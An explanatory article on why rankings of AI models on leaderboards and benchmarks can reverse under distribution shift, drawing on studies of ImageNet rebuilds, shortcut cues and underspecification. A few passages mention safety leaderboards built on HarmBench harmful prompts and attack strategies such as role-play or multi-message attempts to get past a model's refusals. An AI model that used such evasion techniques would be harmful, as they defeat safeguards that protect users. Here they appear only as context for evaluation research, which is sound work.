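# When rankings of AI models reverse under new conditions, and what that means for choosing a model

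## Rankings, distribution shift and reversals: the basic terms

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their scores on a fixed set of test questions, called a benchmark. Developers cite leaderboards as evidence of progress, and companies and public bodies use them to decide which model to adopt. The model they adopt then handles requests that were not on the test, often in another setting and months later. Its score may well be lower there, but a lower score does not show whether it is still better than the models it beat, which is what someone choosing one model needs to know.

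In June 2025, for example, Microsoft added safety leaderboards to Foundry, its catalogue of models that companies can deploy. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, told customers they could use the leaderboards to "identify the safest model" at a given level of quality, and said this would be especially valuable in fields such as healthcare, education and financial services. The ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Each model's score is its attack success rate, the share of those prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is better.

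Suppose a company building a chat service for patients chooses the model ranked first. Its patients will ask about doses and side effects rather than send HarmBench prompts, and a few will try, over several messages, to get advice the service should not give. The top-ranked model may still be the right choice, but the ranking doesn't guarantee it. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that no single open benchmark can represent a system's safety across all scenarios, and directs customers to tools for testing models on their own data.

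### Scores and reversals

A model's score is its average result over a distribution of cases, meaning a population of requests in which each kind of request has a certain frequency. A static comparison is a ranking of models by their scores on a fixed set of test items, run once under one set of conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and the cases that the model meets later. To define a reversal, subtract model B's score from model A's. If the difference is positive under one set of conditions and negative under another, the order of the two has reversed. (For a measure such as attack success rate, count the prompts that the model resisted, so that higher is better throughout.)

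Two models can swap ranks when the mix of test items changes, even if neither model does. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy items and 60% of hard items right, while model B gets 90% and 70%. A is better on easy items by 5 points and worse on hard ones by 10, so its overall lead in points is 5 times the share of easy items minus 10 times the share of hard ones.

| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
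|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88 | 86 | A, by 2 points |
| Two-thirds | 83.3 | 83.3 | Neither |
| 50% | 77.5 | 80 | B, by 2.5 points |

The ranking reverses when the ratio of easy to hard items crosses two to one. A buyer who picks the top model on a test with 80% easy items will therefore have the wrong model if half of their customers' requests are hard, even though every number on the leaderboard was correct.

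*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much a change in the mix of items can change the gap between two models. The paper places every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The gap can change by at most the average distance the test items would have to move along the scale to match the mix in use, multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. In the example, suppose easy items are at 0 and hard items at 1. A's lead goes from +5 to −10 along the scale, a rate of 15 points. Going from 80% easy items to 50% means moving 30% of the items the whole length of the scale, an average distance of 0.3. The product is 4.5 points, which is exactly the swing from A ahead by 2 to B ahead by 2.5. If A had led by more than 4.5 points on the test, with the same rate and the same shift, the order could not have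 reversed.

Sun and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, spreading the items evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. An even spread is only a neutral default for someone who does not know what mix to expect, and an uneven test is the right one for a buyer whose requests are uneven in the same way. But few readers of a leaderboard have chosen how it weights easy items against hard ones.

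A change in the mix of items can reverse the ranking of two models only if each is better at something. If A beat B on both easy and hard items, B could not come out ahead on any mix they shared. In live use, however, the two models may face different mixes, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this can make the better model look worse. In its hypothetical example, both models give a usable answer to 90% of routine writing requests, and the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests against the old one's 30%. But the new model's routine answers are more often excellent, and users who get an excellent answer come back with something difficult. Out of 100 users, the new model gets 80 difficult requests in the second round and the old one gets 10. Over both rounds, the new model's success rate is 81.1%, against 86.65% for the old one, so it looks worse in a live trial even though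 it is at least as good on every kind of request. Live use and fixed tests measure different things, and the example gives a reason not to treat live results as automatically truer.

### What can change between the test and use

The mix of cases is only one thing that can differ. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a change in this mix as sub-population shift, in which the kinds of case stay the same and only their proportions change. For example, HarmBench covers seven categories of harm, including cybercrime, copyright violations and harassment, and the proportions of these will be very different in a service for patients than in one for programmers.

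A request can change in form but not in substance, as when people reword it, translate it or spread it over several messages. Microsoft sends the HarmBench prompts to each model directly, without attack strategies, which are techniques such as role-play that people use to try to get around a refusal. Its ranking therefore reflects how models handle direct harmful requests. A model could be very good at that but mediocre when the same request is disguised.

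A shift can also change the relation between cues and right answers. If nearly every harmful prompt in a safety test names a weapon, a model that refuses whenever a prompt names one will do well on the test. But it will also refuse harmless requests from customers who write crime novels, and it will miss harmful requests that describe a weapon without naming it. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. In the extreme case, called concept shift, the right answer to an identical request changes, as when a regulator revises the recommended dose of a drug.

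The system under test can also differ from the one the buyer uses. A leaderboard ranks a particular version of a model with particular settings, and the buyer may run a later version, add filters or connect the model to tools such as web search. Microsoft runs HarmBench with Foundry's guardrails (its content filters) switched off, but leaves the default ones on for a companion test of hazardous knowledge. A customer who deploys the top-ranked model with filters on is therefore using a different system from the one in the HarmBench ranking. If the filters catch most of what the weaker models let through, the safety gap between first and fifth place may nearly disappear.

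In practice several of these usually change together, but it helps to distinguish them because a buyer can correct for a change of mix with arithmetic. Anyone who knew the separate results for easy and hard items, and expected half of each, could have calculated the 77.5 and the 80 without new tests. When the form of the request, the cues or the system changes, those separate results are out of date, and only new testing can replace them.

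### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Studies of reversals usually compare whole rankings of models and summarize the comparison in one number, most commonly Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

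Five models that finish a test in the order P, Q, R, S, T form ten pairs. If their order in use is Q, P, R, S, T, nine pairs keep the same order and one (P and Q) reverses, so tau is 9/10 − 1/10 = 0.8.

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of their squared changes in rank. Here P and Q each move one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because the changes are squared, one long fall lowers the correlation more than several small moves.

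Both measures give the same weight to a swap at the bottom of the list as to a swap at the top.

| Order in use | Kendall's tau | Spearman correlation | Place of P, the winner on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, T, S | 0.8 | 0.9 | First |
| Q, P, R, S, T | 0.8 | 0.9 | Second |
| P, Q, T, S, R | 0.4 | 0.6 | First |

P is the best choice in the top and bottom rows but not in the middle one, even though the bottom row has by far the lowest agreement. *A General Class of Weighted Rank Correlation Measures* (2020) surveys and extends measures that give more weight to one end of the list. Most of the literature on AI models still reports the unweighted ones.

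Real leaderboards also show, on a larger scale, that two rankings can correlate strongly and still disagree about the top models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, took more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and re-ranked them by an estimate of general ability that removes effects specific to individual benchmarks and to the people who submitted the models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.86 and tau was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs kept their order. Yet only one of the roughly forty models in the original top 1% was still there after the re-ranking, while 64% of the bottom 1% stayed in the bottom 1%. Hardy and colleagues changed the scoring method, not the conditions of use, so their result doesn't estimate how often top-ranked models lose their position in deployment.

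When there are more than two rankings to compare, for example one per language, researchers often use Kendall's W. It is based on the total of each model's ranks across all the rankings, and measures how widely these totals spread around their average. W is the sum of the squared deviations from that average, divided by the largest value the sum could take. For the test order and the first two rows of the table, the totals for P to T are 4, 5, 9, 13 and 14, with an average of 9. The squared deviations add up to 82 out of a possible 90, so W is 0.91. W runs from 0 to 1, but with only a few rankings it averages well above 0 even when they are unrelated. For three unrelated rankings, the average is one third.

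Selection regret is how much worse the chosen model does in use than the best available model would have done. None of the numbers above measures this. For the buyer who chose A and met a half-hard mix, it is 2.5 points. The definition follows *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which calls it simple regret and uses it to judge methods of picking one of 43 image-and-text models for a new task. On a traffic-sign task, an older method matched the true order among the top five better than the paper's own method did, but the paper's method picked the best model. For a buyer who can try out a shortlist, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines regret more leniently, as the gap between the best candidate overall and the best one on the shortlist. Under that definition, a buyer who tried both P and Q loses nothing if Q overtakes P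 in use.

### Falling scores, changed orders and chance

If every model's score falls but their order stays the same, the ranking has not reversed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. A hospital that needs a guaranteed error rate would have reason to worry about that fall, but one that only wants the best model on offer would not.

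Two models swap places when the higher-ranked one loses ground to the other by more than the gap between them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures this on a leaderboard of six models, on which human judges compare answers. Replacing expert judges with crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. With shifts of that size, two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. The six models kept their order, but this was partly luck, because one of the gaps between them happened to be wide. A ranking may therefore stay the same only because no two models on it were close enough to swap.

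Two models can swap places without any shift. A test contains a limited number of items, so a measured score only estimates the true score, which is the average the model would get over the whole population of cases. On a 100-item test, A's lead of 88 to 86 amounts to two items. In a chance reversal, the models swap places only because each test samples a limited number of items, runs or votes. In a real reversal, A is truly better than B under one set of conditions and truly worse under another. Chance reversals may be common. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beats the model ranked next to it, and found statistical support for three. A longer test makes chance reversals rarer but doesn't prevent real ones, because adding items from the wrong mix of cases only gives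 a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

Researchers disagree about which of these possibilities is most common. Some think rankings carry over even when scores do not, because a model that does better on one set of cases tends to do better on others. Others think rankings reverse when models rely on different cues, since a shift can make one model's cues unreliable but not another's. A third view is that many reversals are due to chance, because there was never enough data to distinguish between the leading models.

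## The view that rankings carry over when scores do not

People who think rankings carry over usually concede that scores do not. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book that first appeared online in 2025, Hardt (2026) writes that benchmarks should have failed by the standards of statistics. Statisticians would keep the test items secret, but AI researchers put them on the internet and tuned their models against them for years. Accuracy on one dataset also rarely matches accuracy on another, even a similar one. Yet the field made rapid progress while relying on these tests. Hardt attributes this to the order of models, which he says replicates "to a significant degree" where accuracy does not. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

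On this view, a new dataset is like a harder exam. Everyone's marks drop, but the best students still come top.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether a decade of competition on the same test images had made the scores meaningless. They created the rebuilt ImageNet mentioned earlier and also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten kinds of object, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and period and gave crowd workers the same instructions for checking labels. Then they ran existing models on the new images.

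Accuracy fell on both new tests, by between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10. The newest and most heavily tuned models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had fitted their models to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 on its new version.

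The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test as on the old one, with some changes at the top. ResNet-152, a widely used network, stayed 21st, and the much older AlexNet stayed 64th. The model in first place fell to third, and the fourth-placed model took the lead. Those two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

Recht and colleagues also made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how consistently crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its label. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions, about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks (the standard design of the period) developed in the several years after AlexNet. On every version, a model's accuracy on the old test predicted its accuracy on the new one along a straight line. This small choice in building the test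 therefore affected a model's rank far less than its score.

Recht and colleagues proposed a simple mathematical model of how this could happen, but warned that it may not be the true explanation. Each AI model has a single number for skill, s, and each image has a number for difficulty, t. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an AI model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

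On a test with μ = 0 and σ = 1, a model with a skill of 1.0 gets 76% right and a model with a skill of 1.2 gets 80%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they get 64% and 69%. Both lose more than 10 points, and the better model loses slightly less, as in the real data. No choice of μ and σ can reverse their ranking, because accuracy always rises with skill. By contrast, one skill number per model cannot describe models A and B in the earlier example, where A was better on easy items and B on hard ones.

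### The probit line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They compared each model's accuracy on new cases like those it was trained on with its accuracy under changed conditions, such as satellite images from later years or photos from wildlife cameras in different places.

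They put both accuracies through the probit transform, which is the inverse of Φ. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale the results often fell close to a straight line:

transformed new accuracy = a × transformed old accuracy + b + residual

The slope a says how much of a lead survives. The offset b is the same for every model, and the residual is one model's own distance from the line. Subtracting one model's equation from another's removes b, which is why every score can collapse without any change in the order. If a is positive and there are no residuals, the ranking survives intact. (A negative slope would turn it upside down, and researchers have found such cases too.)

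The fit of the line is usually given as R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for. If the transformed accuracies follow a bell curve, the share of model pairs that swap order is arcsin(√(1 − R²))/π. The last column of the table applies that formula to the fits Miller and colleagues reported, and is only a rough guide.

| What changed | R² | Pairs that would swap |
|---|---|---|
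| CIFAR-10 rebuilt with new images | 0.997 | 2% |
| ImageNet rebuilt with new images | 0.996 | 2% |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 4% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 11% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 24% |
| Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images | 0.44 | 27% |

In one case, models' scores on the original data had no linear relationship with their scores on new data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals, in which models look for breast cancer. Miller and colleagues tested models on a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and imaging methods differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training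 runs did not remove the spread. The original scores would have been almost useless to the new hospital for choosing among these models.

The noise result is odd because random noise seems a milder change than a new continent or decade. Miller and colleagues found that the kind of noise mattered. When they added noise with the same statistical structure as the images, so that it was strongest where the images vary most, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

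They also proved, for a simplified case, why a line might appear. A classifier separates two clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and the change of conditions pushes the clouds in a random direction. When d is large, that direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given classifier relies on. The push therefore does little to favor one classifier over another, and deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

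The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the models. It fails if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, or if one model's earlier training contained information about the change. People who try to get around a chatbot's safeguards are adversaries of this kind, since they keep whichever prompts work on the model they are attacking.

### How large a lead is safe

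Suppose the slope is 1 and the residuals are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two models' residuals then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The models swap ranks when the trailing model's residual exceeds the leader's by more than the original gap between their scores, which happens with probability Φ(−gap/0.071).

| Gap on the transformed scale | Gap in points, starting from 75% accuracy | Chance of a swap |
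|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 39% |

If the slope were one half, each expected gap would be half as large, so with the same residuals a lead of 0.1 would be as likely to reverse as a lead of 0.05 is here.

These odds can occur even when the correlation is almost perfect. Suppose the models' transformed accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the models between 57% and 88%, around an average of 75%. Residuals of 0.05 then give an R² of 0.99. Only about 3% of all pairs swap, because most pairs are far apart, but the chance of a swap is close to 50% for models as closely matched as those at the top of a leaderboard often are.

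First place is even less secure, because any of several rivals can overtake the leader. If a model leads four others by 0.02 and those four are tied, it stays first only about 30% of the time. A defender of rankings can fairly reply that, under these assumptions, picking the wrong model does little harm. At accuracies near 75%, a buyer who picks the original leader loses on average about 1.4 points compared with the best of the five, but on Camelyon17 the same mistake could mean a loss of 45 points.

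Some of these swaps reflect only sampling error, because a residual includes that error as well as a model's true departure from the line. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test has about 2,000 images. At that size, sampling alone gives a model with 90% accuracy an error of about 0.04 on the transformed scale, though models tested on the same images share part of that error.

### Retraining on a different dataset

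A rebuilt test resembles the original, so the ranking may have survived only because little had changed. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore made a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but differed in almost everything else. They chose 1,000 classes that ImageNet lacks and collected 1,000 pictures of each from a web crawl by matching captions to definitions. No human checked the labels. A classifier could identify which of the two datasets a picture came from with 97% accuracy.

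Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine network designs that had marked advances on ImageNet and trained them from scratch on the new pictures. AlexNet got about 40% right and the best design about 60%, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. The relative gains matched too, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on each. Because Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect, they fixed the rules for tuning in advance and gave every design the same budget.

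The perfect match probably involved some luck. Some designs had very similar accuracy, and when Salaudeen and Hardt trained them repeatedly on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. A milder change also swapped the top two. EfficientNet V2 won on unaltered images in both datasets, but ConvNeXt beat it when accuracy was averaged over 17 versions of the test images, including blurred and cropped ones. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had earlier retrained ImageNet designs on other datasets and found a strong correlation, but the order was less tidy on some small, older datasets.

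### The more modest inference

If scores carried over exactly, rankings would too, but models can also keep their order when their scores change, so a claim about order needs less evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka develop this point with ideas from educational testing, where a test result supports a conclusion only if further conditions hold, each of which needs its own evidence. To infer from ImageNet how well models do on other image tasks, one must assume that performance is similar across those tasks. The evidence is against this assumption for accuracy, which drops sharply after small changes to the images. But the evidence is mostly favorable for order, so they call the inference from rankings "more modest and better supported".

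They think it supports using ImageNet to track engineering progress. They treat deciding what to deploy as a further step with its own conditions, such as requiring the rule for choosing to reflect what the user values and be fair to different groups. They also point out that the order of models is more stable than the gaps between them. When experts allowed several correct labels per image, the leads shrank, which makes them easier to lose.

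### Three assumptions

The case for trusting the ranking assumes that the models had similar training, that they differ mainly in general ability, and that the new test measures the same thing as the old one.

In the image studies, most of the models were trained on the same data. Miller and colleagues conjectured that, for changes such as the rebuilt ImageNet, the line predicts new accuracy to within one point, but only for models trained solely on the original data. Even if they are right, two models whose predicted accuracies are less than two points apart could still swap ranks. Models trained differently sometimes follow a different line. On the wildlife photographs, the relation between old and new accuracy was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained from scratch.

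If two groups of models follow different lines, a large lead can reverse even when every model sits exactly on its group's line. Suppose one group loses 0.5 on the transformed scale and the other loses 0.2. A model from the first group with 83% on the test drops to 67.5%, while one from the second group with 76% drops only to 69.4%, so a 7-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit. *LOVM* (2023) provides evidence of such changes among ready-made models that handle both images and text. It found that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy missed changes of order specific to each dataset.

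Language models are further from the ideal because their developers train them on different and largely undisclosed collections of text. In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt accepts that this threatens the validity of rankings, since a worse model may rank higher just because it was trained more on material relevant to the test. He proposes training every model on the same task data before comparing them.

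General ability was a reasonable summary of the older image models. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, which may mean the networks were much alike. General ability is a weaker summary of the language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked these models by estimated general ability, nearly all of the top 1% changed, so reaching the top seems to have depended largely on something other than general ability.

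ImageNot also ranks model designs, while a buyer chooses among finished models. Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs again on the new data, so their result shows that ImageNet rankings identified good designs. A company choosing a chatbot cannot ask each developer to start again with the company's own data. Salaudeen and Hardt caution against assuming that their result extends to benchmarks as measures of a model's capabilities. Recht and colleagues came closer to the buyer's situation by running finished models on new images, but their models had far more similar training than competing chatbots do.

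It was easy to tell that ImageNot measured the same thing as ImageNet, since the task was still to pick one label out of a thousand. This is harder to tell for language models, whose rankings often combine many tasks. Suppose only two models are compared, and model A beats model B on two tasks but loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt concludes in the essay that the stability of the ImageNet era "does not extend to multi-task benchmarks in the LLM era".

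## The view that rankings reverse when models rely on different cues

Some models trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays have learned to look for chest tubes instead. Doctors insert a tube to treat the condition, so many of the X-rays labeled as collapsed lungs show one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the case, which comes from a 2019 study. On test X-rays from the same collection as the training X-rays, a model that looks for tubes may well beat one that examines the lung, but it will miss untreated patients in an emergency room.

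People who expect rankings to reverse think cases like this are common. In their view, some top-ranked models score well by relying on cues that usually accompany the right answer, like a student who notices that the longest answer on an exam is usually correct. On a new dataset where the cue no longer predicts the answer, they expect those models to lose the most accuracy, which can reverse the ranking.

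### A model with two cues

Suppose a safety system can judge requests in two ways. It can work out what the user wants, which gives the right answer 80% of the time both on the test and in use. Or it can use the shortcut from the earlier example and check for the name of a weapon, which is right 90% of the time on the test but only 40% of the time in use. A system that uses the shortcut on a share w of requests scores 80(1 − w) + 90w = 80 + 10w on the test, and 80(1 − w) + 40w = 80 − 40w in use.

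| Share of cases decided by the shortcut | Score on the test | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 82.5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 60 |
| 1 | 90 | 40 |

Each point gained on the test costs four points in use. The two rankings are exact opposites, so Kendall's tau is −1.

Real models also differ in general ability. If ability adds g points to a model's score under both conditions, and g is unrelated to w, the scores become 80 + g + 10w and 80 + g − 40w. Their covariance is Var(g) − 400 Var(w), so the correlation is positive when the standard deviation of g is more than 20 times that of w. In the table below, w has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the last column assumes that g and w follow bell curves.

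| Standard deviation of ability, in points | Correlation between test and use | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.51 | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 15% |

The shortcut does the same damage in every row, but it is hard to see in the bottom row. Both views can therefore be right. A study that compares AlexNet with networks designed years later covers a wide range of ability and will probably find a rising line. A study of near-identical models may find a falling one, and so may a buyer who compares only the top few models on a leaderboard.

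For a single pair of models, the arithmetic is simpler:

lead in use = lead on the test − 50 × (leader's w − rival's w)

The shortcut's accuracy falls by 50 points, from 90% to 40%. If the leader's share of cases decided by the shortcut is 20 percentage points higher than its rival's, the leader loses 10 points relative to the rival, and any test lead smaller than that reverses.

### Planted shortcuts

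In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues produced such reversals on purpose. They compared two ways of training the same small text classifier. Standard training pools the data and lets the classifier use any cue that predicts the labels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the data in two batches and penalizes the classifier for using cues whose reliability differs between them.

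Grunenwald and colleagues trained models to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones. They inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other. They also made a fifth of the labels wrong, so that the reviews' real content would not predict the labels too well. Standard training won by 81.4% to 75.8% while the inserted words were informative, but lost by 11.7% to 67.2% when they always pointed to the wrong label. The ranking reversed in all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. Standard training led by 2.2 to 11.7 points when the shortcut was informative and trailed by 6.9 to 58.1 points when it was misleading.

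Few real-world changes make a cue wrong every time. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in real biographies, although they strengthened it in training and fully reversed it in the final test. On that test, standard training averaged 43% and IRM averaged 79%. Standard training did worst on pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, probably because the model relies more on gender when the description of the work doesn't separate the two jobs well.

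### Inverse correlations in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the pattern without planting a cue in the data. They used Camelyon17, the tissue samples on which Miller and colleagues had found no linear relationship between accuracy on the original hospitals and accuracy on a new one. They started from ten copies of one network, each trained from a different random seed, and retrained only the last layer of each. By varying the seed and length of this retraining, they produced 1,000 models. Among models that shared a starting network, higher accuracy on the original hospitals nearly always went with lower accuracy on the new one.

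The differences on the original hospitals were small, so Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Both the falling pattern and a rising one were then clear. In some groups, accuracy on the new hospital at first rose with accuracy on the old ones, then fell as accuracy on the old ones kept rising.

An earlier large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues showed how researchers could miss it. They kept only the models with the longest retraining and put all ten starting networks on one chart. The falling patterns disappeared, and the models formed a vertical band because they performed about equally well on the old hospitals but very differently on the new one. Researchers who keep only the models with the best test accuracy will see the same band.

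Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets, but they say it is hard to estimate how often this happens in general. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task have beaten all of their models on both the old hospitals and the new one, so the trade-off there isn't inevitable.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that a shortcut made the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new images negative only when the models had also memorized wrong labels. They trained more than 400 models to recognize objects in satellite images, using data in which the kind of object was correlated with the region of the world. With correct labels, the correlation was positive. It turned negative when they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained the models until they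 had memorized every wrong one. When they stopped training earlier, the correlation stayed positive but was weaker.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model has to memorize a wrong label through irrelevant details, which they call nuisance features, because nothing relevant in the image can account for the label. Relying on these features does little harm on familiar data, but a change of conditions can shift many of them at once. They proved a lower bound on the resulting errors for a simple linear classifier. If the classifier gives equal weight to k nuisance features, and the change shifts each of them in the harmful direction by half a standard deviation on average, a case very close to the decision boundary is misclassified with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/8). That is 63% for 8 features and 95% for 24. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on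 familiar data but lowered it under new conditions.

Wrong labels also make the stable cue look worse than it is. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that classified every text correctly would score only 80%, and a model using a shortcut that matched the labels 90% of the time would beat it. This may partly explain why reversals are easier to produce with noisy labels.

### Models that tie on the test

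Models can also score equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data.

They illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 48%.

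To look for the same problem in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained the widely used ResNet-50 network 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a much larger model, that differed only in the last stage of training. They then ran stress tests on all the models, including distorted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

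| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A run's rank on ImageNet poorly predicted its rank on the stress tests. The Spearman correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet ranks was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which is compatible with no relation, and 0.47 for BiT. The spread between runs was about what chance would produce on ImageNet, but larger than that on ObjectNet. These changes in rank are not real reversals as defined earlier, because the runs were effectively tied on ImageNet.

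D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict built into the data, where every good model has to learn the same bad cue. Skin photographs can contain such a conflict, since doctors often draw ink marks around lesions they think are cancerous. But identically trained models differed even in which shortcuts they used, which such a conflict alone would not explain. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The versions differed more in how closely their tendency to link professions with a gender followed the real share of women in those professions, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51.

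Competing products differ from each other far more than these runs do, so their test scores are less likely to tie. But a developer that retrains a model and gets the same benchmark score may still have changed how the model behaves in unusual conditions.

### Reversals inside an average

In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews. In the training data, Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The IRM results below are for a strong penalty.

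| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the verdict | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the verdict | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All reviews pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

Standard training has the higher pooled score but scores almost 10 points lower where the name is misleading, so the bottom row alone does not show that the ranking reverses.

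In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reversals of this kind in standard datasets. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on the original four collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 images in the fifth. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the images that would make this correlation as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

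They measured the correlation on models that the search had not used, so the subset isn't a quirk of particular models. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so the subset isn't just a collection of hard cases either. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The share of a test set that could give a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied widely. It was about half for online comments labeled as toxic or not, but only 6% for PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches.

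An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will find one far more often than a hospital would encounter one by chance. The subset also looked much like the full set. One category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. A hospital could hardly tell from such figures whether its patients resembled the subset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say only, in the published abstract, that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling.

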